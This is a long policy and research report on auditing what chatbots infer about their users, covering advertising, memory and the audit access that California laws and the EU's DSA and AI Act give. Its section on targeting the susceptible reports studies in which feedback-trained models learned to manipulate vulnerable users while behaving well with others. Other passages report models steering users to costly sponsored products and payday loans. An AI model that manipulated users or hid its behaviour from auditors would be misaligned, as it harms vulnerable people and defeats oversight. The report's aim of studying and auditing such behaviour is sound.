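Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze came closest to a switch-off experiment from the outside. OpenAI introduced advertising country by country, so they could compare countries that had it with the EU, which didn't. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S* reports that unpaid visits from ChatGPT's answers to 1,898 websites fell by an estimated 5.9 per cent after the launch (range −12.6 to +1.2 per cent), and by 7 to 8 per cent after an adjustment for different growth in the two regions. The comparison is shaky, since four of the five groups of countries failed a check of whether they had followed the same trend as the EU before the launch. When the researchers simulated 100 launches without advertisements, the combined version of that check flagged 49.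 Even a solid fall could mean that the answers had changed, that users had clicked on the advertisements instead, or that they had used ChatGPT less.

Models can favour a sponsor when an operator tells them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) recounts that Addison Wu and colleagues nudged 23 models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most of them recommended it. *Just Ask for a Table* then looked for ways users could avoid this. The best one, a short request for a table, cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on ten open models and to zero on two OpenAI models. An audit whose prompts all ask for neat comparisons might therefore find nothing in a system that steers people who ask in the ordinary way.

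An operator could also design its system so that the promise is easy to check. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the chatbot write its answer first, without advertising. A separate auction then places finished, labelled advertisements between the sentences, using broad categories such as "hotels" to represent what the user seems to want at that point. Since the sentences and their order never change, an auditor with logs could delete the advertisements and check whether the original answer remains. This check would not reveal a model that had learned to write answers with convenient places for advertisements, but it would narrow the problem to how that one model was trained.

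### Making users easier to predict

A system can change what people intend, as well as what they see, even when no advertiser is involved. Suppose 100 users have asked about removal costs, and the system has to predict where each of them will live next year. Left alone, 40 would move to Leeds, 35 would move to Bristol and 25 would stay where they are. If the system can't tell them apart, its best guess is Leeds for everyone, and it is right 40 times. Now suppose its replies mention Leeds often enough to persuade 20 of the other 60 to move there. The same guess is now right 60 times, so measured accuracy has risen by half even though the system's model of its users is no better.

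If training rewards a system for correct predictions, and the system also writes the replies, then training will strengthen whatever sort of reply tends to come before a correct prediction, even if nobody planned it. This can't happen with a classifier that only produces a score and has no effect on what users read. An auditor should therefore establish early whether the success of a prediction feeds back into the replies or the choice of advertisements, as it does by design in advertising optimised for conversions.

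High conversion numbers don't prove influence either, because the system may have picked people who would have bought anyway. If 50 of 1,000 people who see a removal firm's advertisement hire the firm, and 45 of 1,000 similar people who don't see it also do, the advertisement changed the behaviour of about five people, not 50. Kaiser and Schulze found that 0.37 per cent of visits from ChatGPT's advertisements in the US led to a purchase, compared with 1.17 per cent of visits from paid search. That gives no sign of unusual persuasive power so far, but these rates count everyone who bought, so an auditor would still need a switch-off experiment to measure how many of them the advertisements had persuaded.

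### Targeting the susceptible

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a company trains a chatbot on its users' approval, such as thumbs-up ratings. They used simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulation, and the models learned to manipulate. When only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with the rest. Extra safety training and automatic filtering of bad replies helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The experiment used old models and simulated users, so it is not evidence about any product, but it does show that a chatbot can develop a model of its users when it is rewarded only for pleasing them.

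An audit that reports averages would probably miss this. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, an auditor who draws 100 users at random has a 13 per cent chance of drawing no susceptible user. With two invented users, as in *FORGETMENOT*, the chance is 96 per cent. Larger samples help less than one might expect, because averaging dilutes the effect. If a system raises the rate of harmful advice from 10 to 60 per cent among susceptible users and doesn't change it for anyone else, the overall rate rises only from 10 to 11 per cent. Detecting that rise takes about 14,750 accounts per group, by the table above. If the auditor could test only susceptible users, about a dozen per group would be enough.

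These users are hard to identify because the system may have learned to recognise them by signs that no auditor would think of, so it makes sense to combine methods. An auditor with access to the stored inferences could run one switch-off experiment and break down the results by what the system had inferred about each user.

Later work has found models treating users differently without any such training. Ryan Liu, one of Wu's co-authors, told Yashee, in *As chatbots serve ads*, that in one setting Gemini 3 Pro recommended the expensive sponsored product to 74 per cent of users whose requests suggested a high income and 27 per cent of those whose requests suggested a low one. Low-income users generally got better deals, but in a few settings and models high-income users did, so pooling the models would again hide effects in both directions. When people asked for help with money troubles and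 the sponsor was a payday lender, all but one of the models recommended the loans more than 60 per cent of the time. For an audit, a person in financial distress is a better test case than an average user.

### When memory draws out more

A system can also change how much people reveal. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) reports a switch-off experiment on memory with 300 simulated users. Each user had 24 personal attributes, such as age, income and health insurance, taken from a real US census record. Each had 80 conversations with an assistant that could consult its memory, and 80 with the memory switched off. A model then guessed the attributes from the same kind of record in both conditions, so any difference had to come from the conversations.

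By the later conversations, the records of all four assistants tested revealed more about users with memory on than with it off. Memory made hardly any difference to users' first messages, but 18.5 per cent of their later messages stated or confirmed an attribute with memory on, compared with 12.1 per cent with it off. The assistants caused this difference by mentioning things they already had on file. If an assistant asks Ruth how she is finding the new shift pattern, she will probably answer with a further detail, which also goes into the record. Wrong guesses spread this way too, because users often did not correct them, and the system then recorded them and guessed them again.

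Kaneko and colleagues then removed the assistant's mentions of a randomly chosen group of attributes for ten conversations, leaving another group untouched. The number of newly inferred attributes fell from 96 to 58 per 1,000. Users' disclosures fell about twice as much as the effect of each mention on the next message would predict, so each mention also makes later mentions more likely. Auditors could borrow this design because it randomizes attributes rather than accounts, so every user serves as their own control.

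Refusing to answer didn't protect users either. Uninsured people declined to discuss health insurance 14 percentage points more often than insured people did, and after a refusal the model's next guess leaned towards "not covered", whether or not that was true.

A short audit could have reached the opposite conclusion. With memory on, one model, Qwen3.8-27B, had a less revealing record for up to about the first half of the 80 conversations, because users had to explain more to an assistant without memory. The users were also simulated, and simulated users tend to disclose more than real ones. In a pilot with eight people, the model also first inferred more attributes while memory was on, for every one of them, but eight people are too few to establish the size of the effect. The study did not cover plans like the one ascribed to Ruth, because the researchers replaced any request that would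 have changed a user's attributes, such as moving house.

Instructing the assistant not to state or presuppose a personal attribute unless the user had raised it made the record reveal about as little as it did without memory, while the answers stayed just as helpful. An auditor could ask any operator whether it has tried the same instruction and, if so, how the record changed.

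## What access does the law give auditors?

An operator that has tried such an instruction doesn't have to tell an auditor the result. The GDPR lets users in the EU request their own data, but it doesn't give auditors a right to examine a system. Some newer laws go further. California adopted three laws on AI audits in September 2026, and the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, will apply to ChatGPT in full from January 2027.

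### Adam's Law

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, protects users under 18 from harm by companion chatbots. The governor signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties take effect on 1 July 2027. An earlier California law defines companion chatbots roughly as systems that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, so a general assistant such as ChatGPT may well count as one.

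The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to turn off "persistent conversational memory" for children by default. This means the chatbot can't use earlier conversations in later ones. Only a parent can turn memory on, and it stays off if the child's account isn't linked to a parent's. The rules for 16- and 17-year-olds are looser. An operator may store their old chats for them to continue, provided it doesn't build "durable profiles" from the chats. It can apparently also leave memory on if it has effective controls, such as ones that stop the chatbot from returning to risky subjects from earlier conversations.

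The law doesn't count information that serves to "enable user preferences" as memory, and this exception could be large. Most of the memories about mental states that Dash and colleagues examined recorded desires, and an operator could classify many desires as preferences. "Prefers short answers" is clearly a preference and "Wants to get away from her parents" shouldn't count as one, but the law doesn't define the boundary.

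The advertising rules make a similar distinction. An operator may not use personal information from a chat to target advertising at a child. It may choose advertisements based on the child's age, approximate location and device, and on anything in the current session that relates to the child's "expressed interest in goods or services", but it may not use any of this to profile the child.

Suppose Mia, a 15-year-old in Sacramento, asks a chatbot which running shoes suit flat feet and mentions that her family is moving to San Diego. An advertisement for running shoes in that session is legal, because she asked about shoes. One for bedroom furniture probably isn't, because she expressed no interest in furniture and the system would have to infer it from the move. If the shoe advertisement appears the next day while she is doing algebra, the system has carried her interest from one session to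 another, which looks like profiling. The law doesn't define a session, so an operator could claim that both chats belonged to the same one, though the default one-hour limit on continuous use would make that hard to argue.

### What documents can prove

Adam's Law requires an outside audit of each companion chatbot by 1 January 2029, or before launch if the chatbot comes out later, and then every two years. Operators also need an audit before they release a major change that their own risk assessment links to greater risk for children. The auditor has a right to "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit. This gives grey-box access at best, and the law doesn't define "documentation". An auditor would argue that logs are included, while an operator might hand over only its policies, risk assessments and test reports. The text doesn't mention model weights or a right to run experiments.

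The auditor still has to report whether the operator has "established and adhered to" suitable policies, and documents are much better evidence that a policy exists than that anyone follows it. A retention schedule might require the system to delete the record of Mia's interest in shoes when the session ends. To check that it does, the auditor would need the advertising system's logs or a set of test accounts.

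The test accounts would all have the same age, area and device. Half would ask about running shoes, and the auditor would then count the shoe advertisements each half received in a new session. By the calculation used earlier for removal firms, the auditor would need about 200 accounts in each half to distinguish a rate of 20 per cent from a rate of 10 per cent. The auditor would probably also need devices or app-store accounts registered to children, because under the law operators take a user's age mainly from the operating system or app store.

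| Rule in Adam's Law | What documents can prove | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | That the operator did one, and what it covered | Nothing, unless the results look doubtful |
| Tests of safety settings with children and parents, from 2028 | That the tests took place, and their results | Nothing, unless the results look doubtful |
| Memory off by default | What the default is supposed to be | A test account that mentions a detail in one chat and asks for it in the next |
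| No targeting by personal information from a chat | Which signals the advertising system is supposed to receive | Logs of the signals it did receive |
| No profile built from interests expressed in a session | How long the operator means to keep them | Logs, or matched test accounts |
| Action on a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm | That a procedure exists | Clinicians' reading of a random sample, including conversations the system didn't flag |

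To follow the last of these rules, the operator has to infer what a child intends to do. If it determines that there is such a threat, it must alert a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line, and must then keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. The auditor will therefore find records of the threats the system noticed, but not of those it missed, unless the operator later learned of a death or serious self-harm.

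To protect trade secrets, security or privacy, operators can also limit note-taking, forbid copying and make auditors read all documents on the operator's premises. These limits may be tolerable for a policy manual, but auditors can't check millions of log entries by reading them. They would need to run an analysis on the operator's own machines, and the law doesn't guarantee that they can.

The full report goes to the operator, which has 30 business days to send the state's Attorney General a summary and a signed statement from one of its officers that the summary is accurate. The public gets a "high-level summary" on the operator's website within 90 days. The Attorney General can obtain the full report only "for cause", possibly with redactions, and it then stays confidential. Mia's parents, deciding whether to turn on her memory, would have to rely on the operator's own account of the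 audit.

A child harmed by a breach of the memory rules can sue. Public prosecutors handle profiling that never leads to an advertisement in a chat, and can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Since a child is unlikely to notice such a profile, the audit may be the main way it is discovered.

Until 2032, operators with gross revenue under $500 million in the previous year don't need an audit, although the other rules apply to them. This probably exempts most makers of specialised companion apps. Operators that bar children from their chatbots don't need an audit either. They have to publicly describe how they check ages, but no outsider has to test whether the check works. OpenAI's age classifier reportedly misses some minors, so a service that officially bars children could still have many child users.

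### Who may carry out the audits

California's legislature wrote two versions of the audit section in Adam's Law. One applies if AB 1405, a separate bill about auditors, failed. The other, written to work alongside AB 1405, applies if that bill became law and took effect by 1 January 2027. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state entered the bill in the statute book on 9 September 2026. California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, and AB 1405 sets no later date for the law as a whole, although some of its duties start later. The second version should therefore apply.

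The unused version would have required auditors to list their staff and conflicts of interest, describe their methods and sign the report under penalty of perjury. The official digest printed above the text still mentions the perjury rule for auditors, but the version that applies omits it and leaves the auditor's independence to AB 1405, which requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register. From 1 January 2029, anyone who audits a company's internal controls for compliance with California law on AI must be registered.

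Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work or negotiate for a job with the company they are auditing. They also may not assign anyone who held a responsible role in the audited area at the company in the past 12 months. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead. Researchers who only use test accounts, as Common Sense Media did, probably won't have to register, because they examine what a chatbot does, not the operator's internal controls.

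Under AB 1405, a report must also describe the audit's limits, including material gaps in access. An auditor who asked for logs and got only policy manuals would have to report that. The public might never read it, and the Attorney General's summary could omit it too, because the summary has to cover only the findings on policies, safeguards and controls.

Adam's Law and AB 1405 don't fit together perfectly. Registration becomes compulsory the day the first audits under Adam's Law are due, so an operator audited in 2028 may be able to use an unregistered auditor. The only safeguard would then be the phrase "independent third-party auditor" in Adam's Law. The laws also conflict over records, because AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for ten years, while Adam's Law lets operators stop them from copying or keeping it.

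SB 813, which the governor also signed on 9 September, does not require companies to hire auditors or give them access to anything. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes it as a flexible framework. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that follows one of the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives companies that expect lawsuits a reason to commission one.

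SB 813 could still help supply the pass marks that Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledged were missing. Organisations that apply for the status must propose the metrics and methods they would use, which could include a maximum share of false positives for a classifier of intentions. The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know what is technically feasible, but their employers would benefit from lenient standards.

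### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a status that only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing had held before. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

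OpenAI will have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to minors, to users' mental well-being and to fundamental rights. An outside auditor has to check its compliance every year, as Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026) explains, and fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) adds that OpenAI also has to assess risks before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on them. A rebuilt memory system like the one OpenAI introduced in 2026 might qualify.

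OpenAI has four months from notification to comply. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) puts the deadline at January 2027, while PPC Land puts it at the end of December. The difference hardly matters to auditors, because the first audit will take much longer. The first designated services received that status in April 2023 and published their first audit reports in November 2024. At the same pace, ChatGPT's first report would appear in spring 2028.

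The Act gives these auditors more access than Adam's Law does. Article 37 entitles them to "all relevant data and premises" and to answers to their questions, so an auditor could ask for the logs of what ChatGPT's memory recorded and the results of any switch-off experiments OpenAI has already run. OpenAI will choose and pay the auditor, as operators do in California, but must send the report to the Commission and the Irish regulator and publish a version without confidential material.

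### Which parts of ChatGPT are covered?

Whether any of this reaches the user model could depend on the scope of the designation, which is disputed. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that people mostly use the chat function, which doesn't necessarily search. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. But the Act also covers risks from a service's "related systems", and they think there is a case that the chat function is one.

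The Commission has not ruled out the wider reading. It claims the power to investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and, "where applicable, any related system". Before the designation, it told Tech Policy Press that a language model could fall under the Act if it was part of a designated service (*EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*).

Suppose ChatGPT searched the web when Ruth asked about schools around Leeds but not when she asked about removal costs, and its memory system then combined the two questions into "planning a move to Leeds". If the designation covers only the search function, an auditor could examine the answer about schools but not the conclusion about Ruth. However, OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT may use remembered details to word its searches, so the note could change what a search for flats returns. That makes it hard to argue that the memory system is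 unrelated to the search engine. The link to search is weaker for the age classifier, unless OpenAI uses its result to filter search answers.

### An option without profiling

Designated services that use recommender systems have to offer users a version that doesn't rely on profiling. The European Commission (2023) described this as a right to opt out when it announced the first designations. A video platform can comply by ranking videos by popularity, for example. It is less clear what a chatbot would have to do, or whether it contains a recommender system at all. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU’s move* notes that the answer could significantly affect the business model of an application that adapts its responses to each user. ChatGPT acts much like a recommender system when it suggests three schools to Ruth, but not when it explains how to boil an egg.

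If the duty applies, turning off memory may not satisfy it. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's interests, behaviour or economic situation. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that language models can make such evaluations within a single conversation. OpenAI could offer a chatbot that forgets its conclusions about a user, but the chatbot would still have to work out what the user wants in order to answer. Somebody will have to decide when understanding a request becomes profiling. Adam's Law draws the line for advertising at the end of the session, and the Commission could do something similar for answers.

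### Advertisements and outside researchers

Designated services must also publish a searchable archive of the advertisements they carry. According to PPC Land, each entry includes the advertisement, the advertiser, the dates, the targeting parameters and the number of people reached. The operator must keep each entry for a year after the advertisement last ran. ChatGPT began showing advertisements to European users on its free and cheapest paid plans in August 2026. It initially chose them by conversation topic, the user's general location and device type. An auditor could use the archive to see whether advertisers move to more personal targeting. But the archive won't include prices, so an auditor couldn't use it to confirm Chaudhary and Penn's forecast that advertisers will bid on inferred intentions. It also won't show what ChatGPT had inferred about the people who saw an advertisement.

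PPC Land lists two more articles as relevant to ChatGPT's advertising. One bans advertisements based on profiles of minors, where the operator is reasonably certain that the user is a minor, and the other bans advertisements based on profiles that use sensitive data such as health. Both articles apply to online platforms, but the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine, so OpenAI might dispute that they bind it.

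Researchers vetted by a national regulator have a separate right to request internal data for research on systemic risks. Other researchers can use whatever is publicly accessible on the service, which isn't much for a chatbot because conversations are private. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. A researcher interested in user models could ask OpenAI how many people in each country it has placed in a given category, and how often it has found that category to be wrong. The request would have to concern a systemic risk, and OpenAI could invoke its trade secrets.

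By the end of 2025, the German regulator had received eight applications for vetted access, six of which had been withdrawn, PPC Land reports. The detailed rules had applied only since late October of that year, so these figures are weak evidence of how requests to OpenAI will fare.

### The record of earlier audits

Other platforms have been through these audits since 2024, mostly with large accountancy firms. The auditor rates the platform's compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Under the Commission's rules, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. That is reasonable for a duty with a clear measure, such as how quickly a platform handles complaints, but it would be a serious weakness in an audit of user models, because no agreed measure exists and the auditor might start from the error rate OpenAI considers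 acceptable.

The Commission's fines offer some evidence that the audits have contributed little to enforcement. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly over failures in its advertising archive, but it had published its preliminary findings on the archive in July 2024, four months before the first audit reports came out. In May 2026 it fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. Risk assessments are among the main things auditors must examine, but the Commission had opened the case five months after designating Temu, before the first yearly audit was due.

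In both cases the Commission's own investigators found the faults before the auditors did, so neither is an example of an audit revealing a failure. The audits were not necessarily poor, since an auditor may have reported the same faults later. The X case also shows that an advertising archive can be defective, which matters to anyone who plans to rely on ChatGPT's. Enforcement is also slow. Temu was fined about two years after its designation, and the Act sets no deadline for such cases. OpenAI changed how ChatGPT's memory works in both 2025 and 2026, so a decision that took as long could concern a system that no longer exists.

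### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act is of limited help in auditing user models, since it doesn't require a yearly independent audit of chatbots. OpenAI has duties under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, and Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* (2026) warns that the two sets of duties don't match neatly. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that manipulate people, or exploit their age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that learned to push payday loans on people in financial distress might break that rule, but an auditor would have to prove actual or likely harm as well as the targeting.

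Since August 2025, companies that make general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators. The Commission gained the power to enforce this on 2 August 2026. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand access to its source code on their behalf. This is the closest any of these laws comes to white-box access, but the Commission decides when to use this power, and an auditor can't request access.

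The Act's strictest duties, which include automatic logging, apply to listed "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Advertising and ordinary chatbots aren't on the list. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

Here is what each law offers an auditor of user models:

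| Law | Auditor | Access | Who reads the report | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Outside auditor paid by the operator | All documentation "reasonably necessary", with limits on notes and copying | Operator; Attorney General gets a summary, and the full report only for cause; public gets a high-level summary | Most duties from 1 July 2027; first audit by 1 January 2029 |
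| AB 1405 | Any auditor on the state register | None of its own | The audited company | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| SB 813 | Organisations the state recognises as expert | None; companies take part voluntarily | Not specified; the state gets a yearly report on the organisation's methods | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| Digital Services Act, yearly audit | Independent auditor paid by the platform | All relevant data and premises, and answers to questions | Commission and national regulator; public gets a version without confidential material | Duties apply to ChatGPT from January 2027 |
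| Digital Services Act, research access | Researchers vetted by a national regulator | Data needed to study systemic risks | Public, through the published research | January 2027 for ChatGPT |
| AI Act, model evaluation | Commission, or experts it appoints | The model, and source code if the Commission demands it | Commission | 2 August 2026 |

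## What access would auditors need, and what stands in the way?

An auditor of user models can do most of the work without the model's weights, but not with policy documents alone. For each of the seven checks, this is the least access that could settle it:

| Check | Least access that could settle it | Why less isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Logs, code and settings for every place that can hold an inference, plus white-box access for inferences that exist only in activations | Test accounts can turn up an inference missing from the operator's list, but can't prove that the list is complete |
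| Accuracy | The inferences stored about a random sample of users, and those users' own answers | Only the operator can draw the sample, and only the users know their plans |
| Visibility | The inventory and an ordinary account | The auditor has to know what the system holds to notice what the memory page leaves out |
| Use | A switch-off experiment | Test accounts vary what the user types, not what the system concludes |
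| Influence | A switch-off experiment lasting months, with questions to users before and after | Logs show what people did, not what they would otherwise have intended |
| Sharing | Logs of everything that leaves the system, including advertising auctions | In a test account the auditor can see the advertisement, but not what the advertiser learned |
| Control | Logs from every store after the operator's deletion deadline | A chatbot that no longer mentions a detail may still have it |

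Black-box, grey-box and white-box access differ only in how much the auditor can see. Checking use and influence also requires an experiment, so an operator could hand over every log it has and still leave both checks unsettled. Even an auditor appointed under the Digital Services Act probably can't order a new experiment.

An outsider with only test accounts can show that a system fails an audit, but not that it passes. If a chatbot repeats a deleted passport number after the operator's deadline for erasing it, the system has failed on control. But the operator may still have the number stored even if the chatbot never repeats it. An operator that handles its user models well therefore has something to gain from giving auditors deeper access, since they can't confirm its good conduct from outside.

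### Assurance levels built for catastrophic risk

Auditors of the most advanced AI companies face the same question about much larger dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Their estimates of cost and readiness date from January 2026, and they call the costs very uncertain.

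| Level | Duration | Typical access | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through a programming interface, with safety filters on or off; a little internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of training and testing logs, internal documents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
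| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Parts of the scheme carry over well. Its four categories of risk include addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm, so it covers harm to ordinary users. Brundage and colleagues also warn against treating a company's best-behaved product as representative of the whole. An auditor would make that mistake by finding ChatGPT's saved memory in good order and never opening the advertising profile.

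The levels suit audits of user models less well. An AAL-1 auditor works through the programming interface, which leaves out long-term memory, so the audit could cost half a million dollars and miss everything *FORGETMENOT* found with free accounts. Auditors of dangerous capabilities also like to test a model with its safeguards removed to learn the worst it could do, but an auditor of user models needs the product as ordinary people get it, with memory and advertising turned on.

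AAL-2 gives auditors about the right depth of access, but to the wrong records. Its list of typical access covers training logs, testing logs and the allocation of computing power, and doesn't mention saved memories, conversation logs or advertising records. An auditor could only count on those at AAL-3, which comes with white-box access to every model and years of oversight. That is far more than an auditor needs to check whether a note about Leeds has disappeared. AAL-2's mix of logs, documents and interviews would fit better if it applied to the parts of the product that hold user data.

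The most useful practice to borrow is stating what the auditor took on trust. At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is deceiving them. A finding of no undisclosed user profile would therefore mean little at AAL-1 but a good deal more at AAL-2.

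Outside assessors already work inside AI companies. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study the behaviour of AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four can access source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models. Their task is to find out whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice, not to check what ChatGPT concludes about its users.

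### Private conversations

Operators' best reason for keeping auditors out is user privacy. People tell chatbots about debts, illnesses and partners they want to leave, and they never agreed to let an auditor read these conversations. The conversations also contain details about other people, who may never have used the chatbot. Each additional reader could also leak what they read.

Anthropic appears to withhold user data even from the evaluator it gives the most access. In October 2026, it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Two versions of the same news agency report differ on customer data. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data remains off limits to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level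 access to its models* mentions it only as something Anthropic can have removed from published reports. If NDTV's version is right, even an auditor with employee-level access couldn't count false inferences about real users.

Few of the checks require anyone to read a conversation, though. An auditor can check whether Ruth is moving by comparing the stored entry with her answer, and whether a deletion worked by searching for the entry's identifier. Clinicians do have to read conversations to estimate how many suicidal users a classifier misses, as they did for Stamatis and colleagues, so the privacy objection is strongest for that check. But a stored entry such as "plans to leave her husband" can be as private as the chat it came from, so auditors need ways to check inferences while seeing as little as possible.

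*On-premise review* brings the auditor to the data. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, a guide from a non-profit that builds privacy software, describes how US federal statistical centres do this. A vetted researcher enters the building without electronic devices, analyses the data on a secure computer, hands in the code and leaves without any results. An employee reviews the project, runs the code and sends the output. The auditor can look at real records and notice faults that nobody predicted. But this keeps users' data private only from the outside world, not from the auditor, and the operator decides which records are on the computer.

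*Aggregate queries* return only counts, such as the number of adults whom the age classifier placed in the teen version last month. They work well for rates, but the auditor can't see why any particular guess was wrong. Small counts can also identify people. If a query shows that one user in a village plans to leave a partner, a neighbour may know who it is. Operators therefore withhold small counts or add random noise. Noise of plus or minus ten hardly affects a count of 9,500 but makes a count of four useless, so the rarest and often most sensitive inferences are the hardest to audit this way. If the operator fixes the list of queries, the auditor can't ask anything else.

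*Remote computation*, as OpenMined describes it, lets the auditor write the questions. The operator loads the real logs onto a server, along with a mock version with the same columns and size but invented values. The auditor downloads the mock version, writes a program that works on it, and submits the program. If the operator approves it, the program runs on the real logs and the auditor receives only the answer.

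An auditor who never sees a real record will mostly find the faults they thought to look for. In the case of Lita, a one-line program that counted the different confidence scores would have exposed the broken safeguard, but someone would have had to suspect the fault first. The operator can also refuse to run a program. In the guide's worked example, the operator sees the result before deciding whether to release it, so a dishonest company could withhold only the embarrassing results. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. An auditor should at least publish a list of the programs the operator rejected.

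The auditor also needs to know that the logs are genuine. OpenMined describes five set-ups. In the simplest, the auditor has to trust the operator, and the more elaborate ones add layers of verification. One tool is a *secure enclave*, a chip that produces a fingerprint of the software it is running, so that everyone can check in advance what it will do with their data. An enclave could make the accuracy check much less intrusive. The operator would supply its inferences about 5,000 volunteers, the auditor would supply the volunteers' own answers about their plans, and both would get back only the share of inferences that were false. As of January 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried OpenMined's software with enclaves only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

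With a *consenting panel*, users agree to let the auditor see their records and to answer questions about them. This is the only one of the four methods that can establish what people intended. Like data donation, it leaves out everyone who refuses. It also captures few cases of rare inferences. If the system concludes that one user in 1,000 plans to leave a partner, a panel of 2,000 would contain about two such users. The operator should not know who is on the panel, because it could treat those accounts with special care.

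### Trade secrets and the shortage of auditors

Companies also have trade secrets to protect, such as an advertising system's formula for rating relevance, which is valuable to competitors. Some details are also sensitive for safety reasons. If teenagers learned that an age classifier uses login times, some of them would log in at different hours.

The California Chamber of Commerce and four other business groups opposed Adam's Law while it was still a bill. In an April 2026 letter to a Senate committee, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, they argued that there were too few qualified AI auditors and that companies audited under the Digital Services Act had spent millions of dollars on fees, with a new audit starting as soon as the last one ended. They wrote that audits need clear standards, and that none could exist for something as complex as a platform's effects on minors, on which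 career researchers still disagree. They also objected to letting the Attorney General share audit reports with academics and advocacy groups.

The law as signed largely meets the last of these objections by keeping the full report confidential. The cost objection is weaker than it sounds because smaller companies are exempt for now. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, even a $1 million AAL-2 audit every two years would cost about 0.1 per cent of annual revenue, not counting staff time.

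The lack of agreed standards is the most serious argument against audits, but it applies only to some checks. Nobody has an agreed measure of how far a chatbot may influence a 15-year-old's plans. An auditor can still check whether memory is off by default for a 15-year-old, because that question has a yes or no answer and requires no theory of child development.

Brundage and colleagues agree that there are too few auditors and suggest training academic researchers to help. They point out that companies already let financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers see confidential information. In a merger, for example, a "clean team" may read the other firm's confidential documents but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Auditors of user models also need the weights, the most valuable secret, less than auditors of dangerous capabilities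 do.

AI companies worry that evaluators who work inside one laboratory will carry what they learn to another. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. But engineers will speak less freely with a colleague in the room, and an exclusivity rule would leave fewer auditors available when they are already scarce.

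### Who chooses and pays the auditor

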